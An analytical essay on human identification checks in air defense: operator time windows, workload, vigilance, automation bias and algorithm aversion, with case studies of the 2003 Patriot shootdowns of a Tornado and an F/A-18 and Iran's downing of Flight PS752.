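A single drone gives the crew more time than a supersonic missile because it is slower. If a propeller drone flying at 50 meters per second is detected at 25 kilometers, the crew has more than six and a half minutes. But if 20 of them arrive together, the crew has an average of just under 20 seconds for each, not much more than it had for a single supersonic missile. And a radar may not detect a small drone until it is much closer. If the radar detects 20 drones at 8 kilometers and the crew must stop them by 1 kilometer, the crew has 7 seconds for each.

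When targets arrive faster than an operator can check them, a queue forms. If a check takes 20 seconds and a new drone appears every 30, one operator can keep up. If one appears every 10 seconds, then after a minute six have arrived and the operator has checked three. The operator then has to shorten the checks, skip some of them or let some drones pass. A second operator helps with reading displays and making calls, but the two may still have to share one camera or one radio channel.

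A Ukrainian officer cited by Bode and Watts says that a Buk, the Russian-designed system that shot down Flight 17, can engage six targets in 90 seconds. That averages 15 seconds per target, including the machine's own work. A crew using the system at full speed has very little time to check what each target is.

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* (2025), Grigoraș and Mușat write that even advanced counter-drone command systems rely on operators to examine each radar track and activate a weapon against each hostile one. Operators also have to keep track of friendly aircraft, choose between weapons and coordinate the rest of the battle at the same time. They argue that this manual work gives a drone swarm time to get through and takes the operator's attention away from identification.

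Grigoraș and Mușat propose that people, assisted by AI, keep the authority to identify targets, while choosing a weapon, firing it and checking the result are automated. This division makes sense because it could give operators more time for identification. If an operator spends 10 seconds identifying each drone and another 10 assigning a weapon, automating the second task would let the operator identify twice as many drones, or spend twice as long on each. However, Grigoraș and Mușat offer no measured times. They also claim that automated interception would be "completely free of human error", but the people who write and configure the software can make mistakes. They suggest that operators should eventually move from in the loop to on the loop, and that full autonomy may be acceptable when the threat is severe, though a severe attack is also when an operator has the least time to catch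 a mistaken identification.

Displays that summarize the data can also save time, but they may leave out information the operator needs for a check. Cummings and colleagues report preliminary results in which military personnel matched missiles to missions. Participants generally found that a detailed display created too much work, while a graphical display supported by a search algorithm didn't give them enough detail to understand the problem fully.

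### What experiments have measured

People tend to make more mistakes when they have to answer faster. It is harder to say how steeply accuracy falls in an air defense cabin, or when an extra ten seconds stops helping.

An experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2004) concerned workload more than speed. Participants supervised simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets, which arrived every two or four minutes. Each participant managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with about 14 people at each level. Cummings and colleagues report that performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, regardless of how often targets arrived. They add that air traffic control studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

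The result supports the concern about saturation, because performance fell even though the participants gave only high-level instructions and didn't steer manually. But 16 isn't a safe limit for an air defense crew. The participants were controlling missiles they knew were their own, had minutes between new targets, and didn't have to tell an airliner from an attacker in 15 seconds. Testing that would take an experiment in which trained crews see the same mixture of friendly and hostile tracks with 15 seconds, one minute and four minutes to decide, and researchers count both the friendly aircraft the crews shoot down and the attackers they let through.

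### The cost of waiting and the cost of firing

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the U.S. frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. According to Bode and Watts, the crew had observed the aircraft for an hour, and the captain had decided not to engage it. The *Stark*'s crew had far more time than any crew in the table of reported times, which shows that having more time doesn't guarantee a correct decision. The United States then loosened its rules of engagement in the region, giving commanders more freedom to fire, and the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655 fourteen months after the *Stark* attack.

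A crew therefore has to weigh a wrongful shot against a missed attack. If *p* is the probability that the target is hostile, and the crew must decide now, firing is the less costly choice when

*p × cost of a missed attack > (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful shot*

If a missed attack and a mistaken shot are equally harmful, the crew should fire when *p* is above 50 percent. If a missed attack is five times as harmful, the threshold drops to 17 percent.

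A check is worth making if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. The earlier crew with the broken IFF set faces even odds that a target is hostile and has a camera that is right nine times out of ten. Over 100 such targets, 50 are hostile and 50 friendly. This example assumes that every interceptor hits, and it counts a wrongful shot as one unit of harm and a missed attack as five. A crew that fires at once shoots down all 50 friendly aircraft, causing 50 units of harm. A crew that checks the camera first and follows what it shows shoots down 5 friendly aircraft and lets 5 attackers through, for 5 + 25 = 30 units. The check is worth making if the delay lets fewer than four additional attackers through.

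If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, checking now does more harm (5 + 50 = 55) than firing at once, even if the check takes no time. When the camera shows a friendly aircraft, the crew still has a 10 percent chance of facing an attacker. That is above its firing threshold of about 9 percent, so it would fire whatever the camera showed. More time wouldn't help this crew, but a better camera might.

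Ballistic missiles are a poor case for a human check on both counts. At 1,500 meters per second, a plausible speed for a short-range ballistic missile, the window in the original example is six seconds. A radar can usually detect such a missile from farther away because the missile flies high, and detection at 80 kilometers would give the crew about 43 seconds. But a check would prevent few wrongful shots, because almost no friendly aircraft could follow the same path. The main danger is that the track is false, as it was when Patriot batteries shot down a U.S. Navy F-18 in April 2003. An operator who suspects a false track needs to know whether another radar also detects the object, and a data link can provide that information faster than a person can.

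The operator has more reason to check a slow or distant aircraft, and more time to do it. If an aircraft flying at 150 meters per second is detected at 100 kilometers, the crew has more than ten minutes before it must launch to hit the aircraft at 5 kilometers. This assumes the aircraft must come close to do harm. If it might carry a missile it can release from 60 kilometers away, the crew has to hit it before it gets that close, which cuts the time before launch to about three minutes.

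The U.S. Army tried to give Patriot crews more time during the 2003 war. Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, units kept their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look", although the F-18 shootdown happened under this arrangement. Later rules required batteries to get specific authorization from an Air Force controlling authority before engaging. Hawley, quoted by Bode and Watts, thinks this decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missile engagements were too short to wait for permission. A call for permission that uses up all the time available against a ballistic missile would take only a small part of the ten minutes available for a distant aircraft.

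## How supervising automation affects attention and judgment

An operator who has ten minutes to check an aircraft may still miss the system's mistake, because they may have stopped paying attention, be busy with other tracks, or not know the system well enough to notice that its answer is odd. In their review for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, Hawley and colleagues traced problems like these to the supervisor's job, because automation takes over the continuous work that kept earlier operators in touch with events. They concluded that good supervision needs a skilled operator in fairly continuous contact with the system, although designers often automate to remove that contact.

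### When little happens

*Workload Transition* traces the study of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, to wartime observers who monitored equipment for signs of enemy submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he reproduced the decline in a laboratory with a simulated radar display.

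Hawley and colleagues cite later research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can write the entries without thinking. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports that Patriot operators on deployment typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time, and that they rarely practice long watches beforehand.

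In an MIT experiment described by MIT News, participants spent a four-hour shift supervising four simulated drones. They told the drones where to search, labeled targets as hostile or friendly using a color code, and ordered attacks on the hostile ones. The simulation required their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The researchers filmed the participants, who were distracted almost half the time. The person with the highest score also paid the most attention.

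Less attention did not always mean worse results. Participants generally reacted faster to system-generated events as the shift went on. An MIT thesis on a similar mission, *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, also found that attention fell from hour to hour but low workload did not necessarily reduce performance. One plausible explanation is that a distracted person can still respond to a prompt. When the system raises an alert, an air defense operator will probably look up in time to press a switch. But they may not have seen where the aircraft came from or how it behaved over the previous five minutes, which they would need to know to doubt the system's label.

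*The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, an FAA study with a simulated radar display, found that participants took longer on average to detect a signal as time passed, but only on the busiest of three displays, which showed 16 targets. The average rose mainly because very slow responses became more common. Suppose an operator has 15 seconds to veto a launch and normally notices a problem in 3 seconds, but after an hour takes 20 seconds in one case out of ten. The average rises only to 4.7 seconds, but the operator misses the veto window one time in ten. The study also found no major change in participants' arousal, so an operator can respond late even when wide awake.

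The decline also depends on working conditions. Bergum and Lehr's *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* describes 14 experiments by the Army's air defense research unit at Fort Bliss, Texas. The last experiment tested combinations of the three conditions with the strongest effects to find which kept people most alert.

### When too much happens

A quiet watch can become overloaded within a minute. Cummings and colleagues describe the relationship between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with people doing best under a moderate workload and worse under a much lighter or heavier one. As an example of overload, they cite the Tomahawk experiment, in which participants did worst with the most missiles.

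Overloaded people also prioritize tasks badly. In a 1991 experiment cited by Cummings and colleagues, Moray and his co-workers gave participants the best possible rule for scheduling their tasks. Under enough time pressure, the participants could not apply it and fell back on much poorer rules of thumb. Similarly, an air defense crew under attack may know which tracks most need a second look but still check them in the order the computer presents them.

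Another response to overload is attentional tunneling, in which a person concentrates on one piece of information and neglects the rest. Patriot soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that this usually starts when an operator can't decide what some data mean, and that a cluttered screen or a lack of confidence makes it worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators faced hundreds of alarms in a very short time. Cummings and colleagues write that the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong explanations and ignoring some information that didn't fit.

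Independent evidence about a target can add to an operator's workload, because it often arrives as an interruption, such as a radio call or a message from another unit. In experiments cited by Cummings and colleagues, people lost time and accuracy when they switched between tasks, and even considering a switch hurt their performance. A ten-second call to another unit therefore takes up more than ten seconds of a busy operator's attention.

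Dividing the work between Patriot's two console operators should help, but the soldiers regarded "double-hatting", where one operator has to both manage the system's settings and control its fire, as an inevitable part of the job. When that happens during an attack, nobody may be free to look for friendly aircraft.

### Losing the picture

Situation awareness is perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. For example, an operator might see a track at 3,000 meters, realize that it is an airliner that took off late, and expect it to turn south along its usual route. An operator who has followed the aircraft can tell that a sudden "hostile" label doesn't fit, while one who has just looked up sees the label and the current numbers and has to reconstruct the rest.

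Hawley and colleagues cite evidence that people outside the control loop are slower to notice abnormal conditions and to intervene. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the operator can no longer correct it. A Patriot operator has to keep track of the system as well as the airspace. Some soldiers warned that losing track of the system's operating mode could lead to fratricide if nobody corrected the mistake.

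Researchers have found situation awareness difficult to measure. They can pause a simulation and question participants, but the pause may disrupt the task, and participants who expect questions may behave differently. Asking people to rate their own awareness mostly shows how they judge themselves. The Patriot soldiers disagreed about whether an evaluator could observe awareness directly. Some said a lack of it might become apparent only in the review after an exercise, so an operator who has lost awareness may not know it at the time.

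More information on the screen won't necessarily restore the operator's understanding of the situation. In a 2000 experiment by Bolstad and Endsley, also cited by Cummings and colleagues, giving shared displays to team members who sat together unexpectedly contributed to worse performance because the displays increased their workload. A second source of evidence about a target could have the same effect if the operator has to monitor it constantly instead of consulting it when a doubt arises.

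### Skills that fade and knowledge that never forms

Over months and years, operators can lose skills they no longer use because the computer does the work. Hawley and colleagues point to airline pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls and lose proficiency at flying by hand. Crews may also get out of practice at working together, because automation gives them fewer reasons to talk. Checking a target requires skills such as judging an aircraft's flight path, comparing raw radar returns and getting a useful answer from another unit quickly. An operator who has only ever read the computer's label may not be able to identify an aircraft without it.

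This argument is reasonable, but Hawley and colleagues report no experiment that measured how fast air defense operators lose these skills. They also raise a warning from the 1980s by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automated systems might be "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work manually. Later operators never had those skills, so a refresher course would not be enough.

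A supervisor also needs a mental model of how the system turns its inputs into displays and actions. Designers often automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. According to Hawley and colleagues, these tasks may not form a coherent job, which makes it hard for the operator to develop a usable model. In the earlier example of a battery with a broken IFF set, an operator with a good model would notice that every aircraft had stopped answering and suspect the set, while an operator without one would see only aircraft that had failed to answer.

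Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, averaging 6.9. Difficulty combining critical information to maintain situation awareness came second, at 5.6. Automation bias scored only 3.0, and double-hatting came last at 2.8. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment. A soldier might know which setting to change after an order but not how the change affected the system's performance.

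These were opinions from a small group, not measurements of error, but the group knew the equipment well. The trainers averaged 13 years of Patriot experience and the operators 2.9. Their answers suggest that the problems are connected. An operator who doesn't know how a maintenance fault can distort track identification has little reason to question the result, and an observer may see this as blind trust.

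### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gives no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. An air defense operator would make an error of omission by ignoring an attacker that the system had labeled friendly, and an error of commission by firing on an airliner that it had labeled hostile.

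Cummings and colleagues explain automation bias partly as a way to save mental effort. Operators can also learn it from working with a reliable system. Suppose a system mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator checks 20 tracks per shift. On average, the operator will encounter one error every 50 shifts, and the other 999 checks will find nothing wrong. Experiments fit this explanation. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In a simulated command task cited by Hawley and colleagues, Rovira and her co-workers found that more reliable automation did more damage when it failed.

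The best-known experiment on the subject tested almost exactly what triangulation requires. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants an automated monitoring aid and others none. According to a summary by Cummings and colleagues, people with the aid made fewer errors than those without it while it worked properly, but significantly more when it missed an event or recommended the wrong action, even though they had reliable evidence that could have corrected it. An independent source on the operator's console therefore does not guarantee a check, because the operator may never look at it.

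Cummings found the same automation bias in a time-pressured military task. In her 2004 study, a decision aid recommended a single way to redirect missiles to newly emerged targets, and participants tended to accept it. This setup resembles an air defense system that presents one label and a switch to confirm it. Cummings and colleagues also attribute the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to automation bias, but this is an interpretation of accidents in which several things went wrong.

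The Patriot soldiers were less worried. Most ranked automation bias low, saying the Army's training stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply give in to the system when deciding whether to fire. This is encouraging, but people are not always good judges of their own biases. The warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on the system, expressed more concern than the other groups, though the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

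### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how future officers respond to machine advice about aircraft. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were also 25 or younger, had attended university, and had taken part in an identical experiment in nine countries in 2022.

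Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. They also randomized whether the advice was correct, so it was wrong about half the time.

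Kahn and colleagues used the five easier rounds to measure automation bias, because respondents could see all three features and check the advice for themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, all rounds | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
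| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets deferred to the AI less than the public did, switching to its wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds, compared with 143 of 1,592. The fairest comparison covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. In that comparison, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of switching is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 percent lower.

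The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Neither factor had a significant effect on the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the adviser deserved.

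They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that the experiment can't prove it. A simpler possibility is that many members of the public were guessing. They scored 52 percent in the practice rounds, and guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Practice scores did not predict bias in the statistical model, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two groups also differed in nationality and in the year of the survey, and AI became much more familiar between 2022 and 2025.

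### Rejecting a right answer

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment. It is just as dangerous in air defense. An operator who rejects a correct "hostile" label may let an attacker through, and one who rejects a correct "friendly" label may shoot down an airliner.

In a simple example, a system classifies 100 tracks as friendly or hostile and gets 95 right. The operator, judging alone, would get 80 right, and their errors are independent of the system's. On average, both are right on 76 tracks and both are wrong on 1. They disagree on the other 23, and the system is right on 19 of those. An operator who always followed their own judgment would correct 4 of the system's errors and introduce 19 new ones. With an independent source that is right 99 percent of the time, the same operator could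 correct about 5 errors and introduce about 1. So this operator would usually be wrong to overrule the system on a hunch, but not on good independent evidence.

Distrust often starts with a real failure. Hawley and colleagues cite work by Lee and Moray showing that trust recovers slowly after automation fails. If the faults are systematic, people distrust the system until they understand the pattern and can work around it. People also tend to trust a system less when they can't see how it reaches its answers. An operator with a poor mental model of when the system fails may therefore trust it when it is wrong, or stop trusting it altogether after one false alarm.

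Kahn and colleagues found almost identical rates of aversion among cadets and the public, and concluded that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That conclusion may be too strong. They write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice. Since the advice was randomly right half the time, it should have contradicted the cadets in about 262 of those rounds, but the analysis includes 516.

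The count of "aversion" may therefore include many rounds in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. If about half of the 516 rounds had correct advice, the 229 cases of aversion would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is much better evidence about accepting wrong advice than about rejecting correct advice.

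The cadets did express more doubt than the public about AI in general. Members of the public who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points. That skepticism would protect a crew from a poor system, but it could make the crew perform worse with a very good one.

Fear of blame may also affect which error an operator makes. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An operator who fears blame may therefore prefer to do nothing, not approving a correct "hostile" label in semi-automatic mode or not stopping a mistaken launch in automatic mode.

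### From students to trained crews

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes a long dispute over whether the decline in vigilance found in the laboratory also occurs in real jobs. Skeptics argue that working operators often get breaks, and that typical laboratory displays bore people and take away their sense of control. Others reply that automation makes real jobs more like the laboratory task, however good the display is, because it turns active operators into monitors. The wartime observers are some evidence that the laboratory results apply to real jobs, since they were trained people who showed the decline on real missions before anyone studied it in a laboratory. How large the decline would be in a Patriot crew that can talk, share the watch and take breaks is much less certain.

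Experience should help with situation awareness. Highly skilled people can maintain it with less effort and regain it faster after an interruption, according to research cited by Hawley and colleagues. Experiments with students may therefore overstate how much situation awareness a good crew would lose. Experience protects less against automation bias. In a 1994 experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, commercial pilots accepted computer-generated flight plans that were significantly worse than the alternatives.

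The West Point cadets differ from a trained crew in ways that could change the result in either direction. A crew knows its system, has practiced with it and may have seen it fail, which should make wrong advice easier to recognize. But the cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey, nobody's life depended on their answers, and they had no long record of correct advice to make them complacent, while a Patriot operator may have watched the system label thousands of tracks correctly before it makes a mistake. The cadets also always gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas an air defense operator usually sees the system's label first. Because every recommendation in the experiment came after that first answer, Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, such as failing to notice an attacker that the system has not warned about.

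## When the operator has no second source: Patriot in 2003, flights MH17 and PS752

Automation bias matters when an operator has evidence against the system's answer and doesn't use it. In several mistaken shootdowns, the operator had almost no such evidence. A Patriot crew in Kuwait in 2003 and a Tor crew in Tehran in 2020 fired without a working direct link to people who could probably have identified the aircraft. The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 may have been in the same position, but investigators have learned much less about what it saw.

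### The Tornado and its silent transponder

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of British jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing him and the navigator. The Ministry of Defence gives the time as 23:48 on March 22, 2003, which was 02:48 on March 23 in Kuwait. The time difference probably explains why published accounts disagree about the date.

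The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight toward the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed.

The British board of inquiry traced the label to the criteria in Patriot's software. They were written to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, so they matched a wide range of flight paths, including the Tornado's as it started descending toward the base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, but with so many coalition aircraft flying, broader criteria also matched more friendly flight paths.

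The computer had labeled the track a missile partly because it didn't respond to IFF queries. The crew's only check was to query it again, and they got no response. The board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. But once the transponder had failed, the crew could not detect the mistake by querying again, because the same failure had helped cause it.

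Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft also reported no problem. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The airspace plan included a procedure for aircraft returning with a dead transponder, but the pilot and navigator could only have followed it if they had known about the fault.

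Patriot's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout. But the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and the board concluded that this made the accident more likely. A Mode 1 query might have saved the Tornado if the power failure disabled only the encrypted part of its transponder, because the aircraft could still have replied in that mode. If the whole transponder failed, the Patriot crew would again have received no reply.

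The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it could reach its battalion only by a radio relay through a neighboring battery, which had voice and data links. The board suspected that this isolation also made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes. The delay may therefore have deprived the crew of both a second way to query the aircraft and a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with this picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

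Under the four-part test, the crew had the power to withhold fire but lacked an independent source. It had about a minute, enough to read a friendly track already on the screen but perhaps not to ask a question by voice through another battery and wait for the answer. Its ability to interpret evidence was also doubtful, because its training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms.

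The crew also believed they were the target. They could have responded to a real anti-radiation missile by switching off their radar, which removes the signal the missile follows, although some of these missiles can continue toward the radar's last known position. Switching it off would also have left the ground troops they were protecting without cover against ballistic missiles. Holding fire would have seemed very risky to the crew, and the evidence they had gave them little reason to accept that risk.

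The board listed eight contributory factors. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and picked out three: the failed transponder, the broad classification criteria, and rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that had lost its IFF. The board also criticized the planning of the return route, which did not account for the Patriot batteries' locations and missile range. The head of RAF Strike Command then recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after takeoff. If the Tornado's transponder was silent from the start of the mission, as the lack of recorded replies suggests, this test would have revealed the fault before the aircraft reached Iraq.

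### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After losing the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby to allow a "second look", but this safeguard failed within two weeks. According to Hawley, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, in charge at the battalion's control post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

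The director wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting kept them from firing. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know this or forgot it in the heat of the moment. The first launcher to become ready fired automatically, and its missile destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18.

The director was formally in the loop, because the system could not fire until a person acted. But the switch that the Army had turned into a safety catch already had another meaning. The director understood "ready" as an instruction for the launchers to prepare, and did not realize that it also allowed the system to fire, because the engagement had already met every other condition.

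An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for not terminating the engagement, because it judged that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, in which investigators who know the outcome overestimate how clear it was beforehand. He argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. Whether the reprimand was fair depends on what the screens showed during the few seconds of the missile's flight, but the full inquiry reports are classified.

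It is also unclear whether the computer mislabeled a real aircraft or displayed a target that did not exist. Hawley (2007) wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the F/A-18 was misclassified as a ballistic missile, but his later account describes a false track. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) An operator would need different evidence in each case. An IFF query can clear a real jet that the computer has mislabeled, but a false track caused by interference has no transponder to answer, so the operator needs a second radar to show that this part of the sky is empty.

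In either version, the director lacked an effective power to act on a doubt. He had a way to hold fire, but he gave it up with an order that he thought would keep his options open. He was less isolated than the crew in Kuwait because his post was connected to several batteries, but this helped him little when he had lost track of what his own system was about to do.

### Two wrong shots out of eleven

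U.S. Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the main combat phase of the 2003 war. Hawley counts nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two fratricides, which killed three aircrew. That is a fratricide rate of 18 percent, but with only 11 engagements, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent. Another war fought with the same system and crews could easily have produced a much better or much worse result.

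The average also combines two labels with different results. If the F/A-18 counts as a supposed ballistic missile, Patriot units fired on ten tracks with that label and were right about nine. The only track they fired on as a supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case can't give a reliable error rate, but it supports the British board's complaint that the criteria for the anti-radiation label were too broad.

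The rate leaves out a case of friendly fire in the opposite direction. On March 24, between the two shootdowns, the pilot of a U.S. Air Force F-16 received a warning that a ground radar had locked onto his aircraft. He fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery south of Najaf. The missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody. The pilot had much the same problem as the crews on the ground, because he had to decide quickly whose radar was tracking him.

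According to Hawley, the Army already had results from a series of operational tests showing that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify tracks. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and neither operator training nor crew procedures covered it. Soldiers went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so a crew that saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile had no particular reason to doubt it.

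The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at both the battery's control station and the battalion post. Its board of inquiry criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over judgment, and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". But the British board called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the crew had completed training that taught soldiers to carry out a routine quickly, but not to work out when it had gone wrong. Hawley uses the researchers Klein and Pierce's word "experiosclerosis" for soldiers who think they are ready for combat because they are good at the drills.

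In the summer and fall of 2004, Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries into the two shootdowns, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train, but did not conduct a new investigation. A general had asked them how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. They attributed most of the responsibility to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before, and the Army later changed both its rules and its training. Their interpretation is well informed, but it can't establish that a better-trained crew would have spared the Tornado, because that crew would still have seen a missile symbol, received no transponder reply and had no direct link to its battalion.

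### Flight 752

At about two in the morning on January 8, 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed U.S. and allied troops. Expecting the United States to strike back, Iran put its air defenses on their highest alert and stationed launchers near Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport, which stayed open. One of these launchers, a Tor at Bidkaneh, west of the capital, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after takeoff, killing all 167 passengers and nine crew.

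Both official accounts of the downing of PS752 have weaknesses. Iran's investigators, who issued their final report in March 2021, treated the military's conduct, apart from the operator's actions, as outside their task. The Government of Canada published a critical analysis three months later. Its team consulted weapons experts and classified intelligence but had no access to the launcher, its recordings or the operator. Canada had also lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. Most of the information in both accounts about events inside the vehicle comes from the Iranian military.

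| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The Tor reaches its position west of Tehran |
| About 02:00 | Iran fires missiles at the bases in Iraq |
| About 04:00 | The military takes over clearance of departing flights |
| 04:54 | The crew moves the Tor 100 meters, according to Iran |
| 05:00 to 05:39 | Four airliners take off |
| 05:54 | Flight 752's clearance request reaches a military-run coordination center |
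| 06:07 | The crew switches the Tor from standby to operation, according to Iran |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects it |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit voice recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

A Tor must be aligned to north for its radar picture to be correct. According to Iran's final report, the crew did not realign the system after moving it, and the picture was off by 105 degrees. An earlier Iranian report put the error at 107 degrees (Binnie, 2020). Using the earlier figures, World of Aviation explains that the airliner was flying northwest, on a heading of 309 degrees, but appeared on the operator's screen to be heading northeast, at 56 degrees. An aircraft that had just left Tehran's airport therefore seemed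 to be coming from the direction of Iraq, into which Iran had fired its missiles and from which it expected an attack.

The error rotated the whole picture around the launcher but still showed correctly how far away a target was, whether it was approaching, and its speed and height. The operator could therefore have noticed that the target was climbing, as an airliner does after takeoff and an arriving cruise missile normally doesn't. The experts the Government of Canada consulted did not know how precisely the Tor displayed height, so it is uncertain how clear the climb would have been.

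The Canadian analysis is not entirely consistent about how much the operator should have been able to see. It states in one place that a Tor in good condition, used properly, should let an operator distinguish a large airliner from a cruise missile, and in another that the system can't easily do so by itself, which is why militaries usually connect it to a command network. The two statements may be compatible if a careful operator can tell the difference from height and speed but the system doesn't flag it. They still lead to different judgments of the operator, who misread evidence he had if the first is right, but needed evidence from elsewhere if the second is.

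A faulty alignment would also have made some seemingly independent checks unreliable. Crews of older systems in some countries mark the civil air lanes on their radar displays. If the picture is rotated, an airliner in the middle of its lane appears outside it. If the operator was responsible for a sector facing Iraq, the error would have moved the airport's traffic into that sector. The Canadian team's experts thought he might then have focused on anything that appeared there and neglected signs that it was an ordinary departure.

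Air traffic control received the airliner's transponder signal until the first missile exploded, but the Tor may not have been able to receive it. Russian IFF sets are known to send their queries in a different frequency band from the one civil transponders use, so an airliner can fail to reply because it never receives the query. The Canadian team could not determine whether this Tor had such a set or whether anyone had turned it on.

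The Tor also has a television camera. It was still dark, but the operator might have seen the airliner's flashing anti-collision lights through the camera, unless other lights near the horizon interfered. The camera is on the same vehicle as the radar and presumably turns with it, so it should have pointed at the target even if the system's north reference was wrong. It was possibly the best independent source available to the operator. Iran has not disclosed whether he used it.

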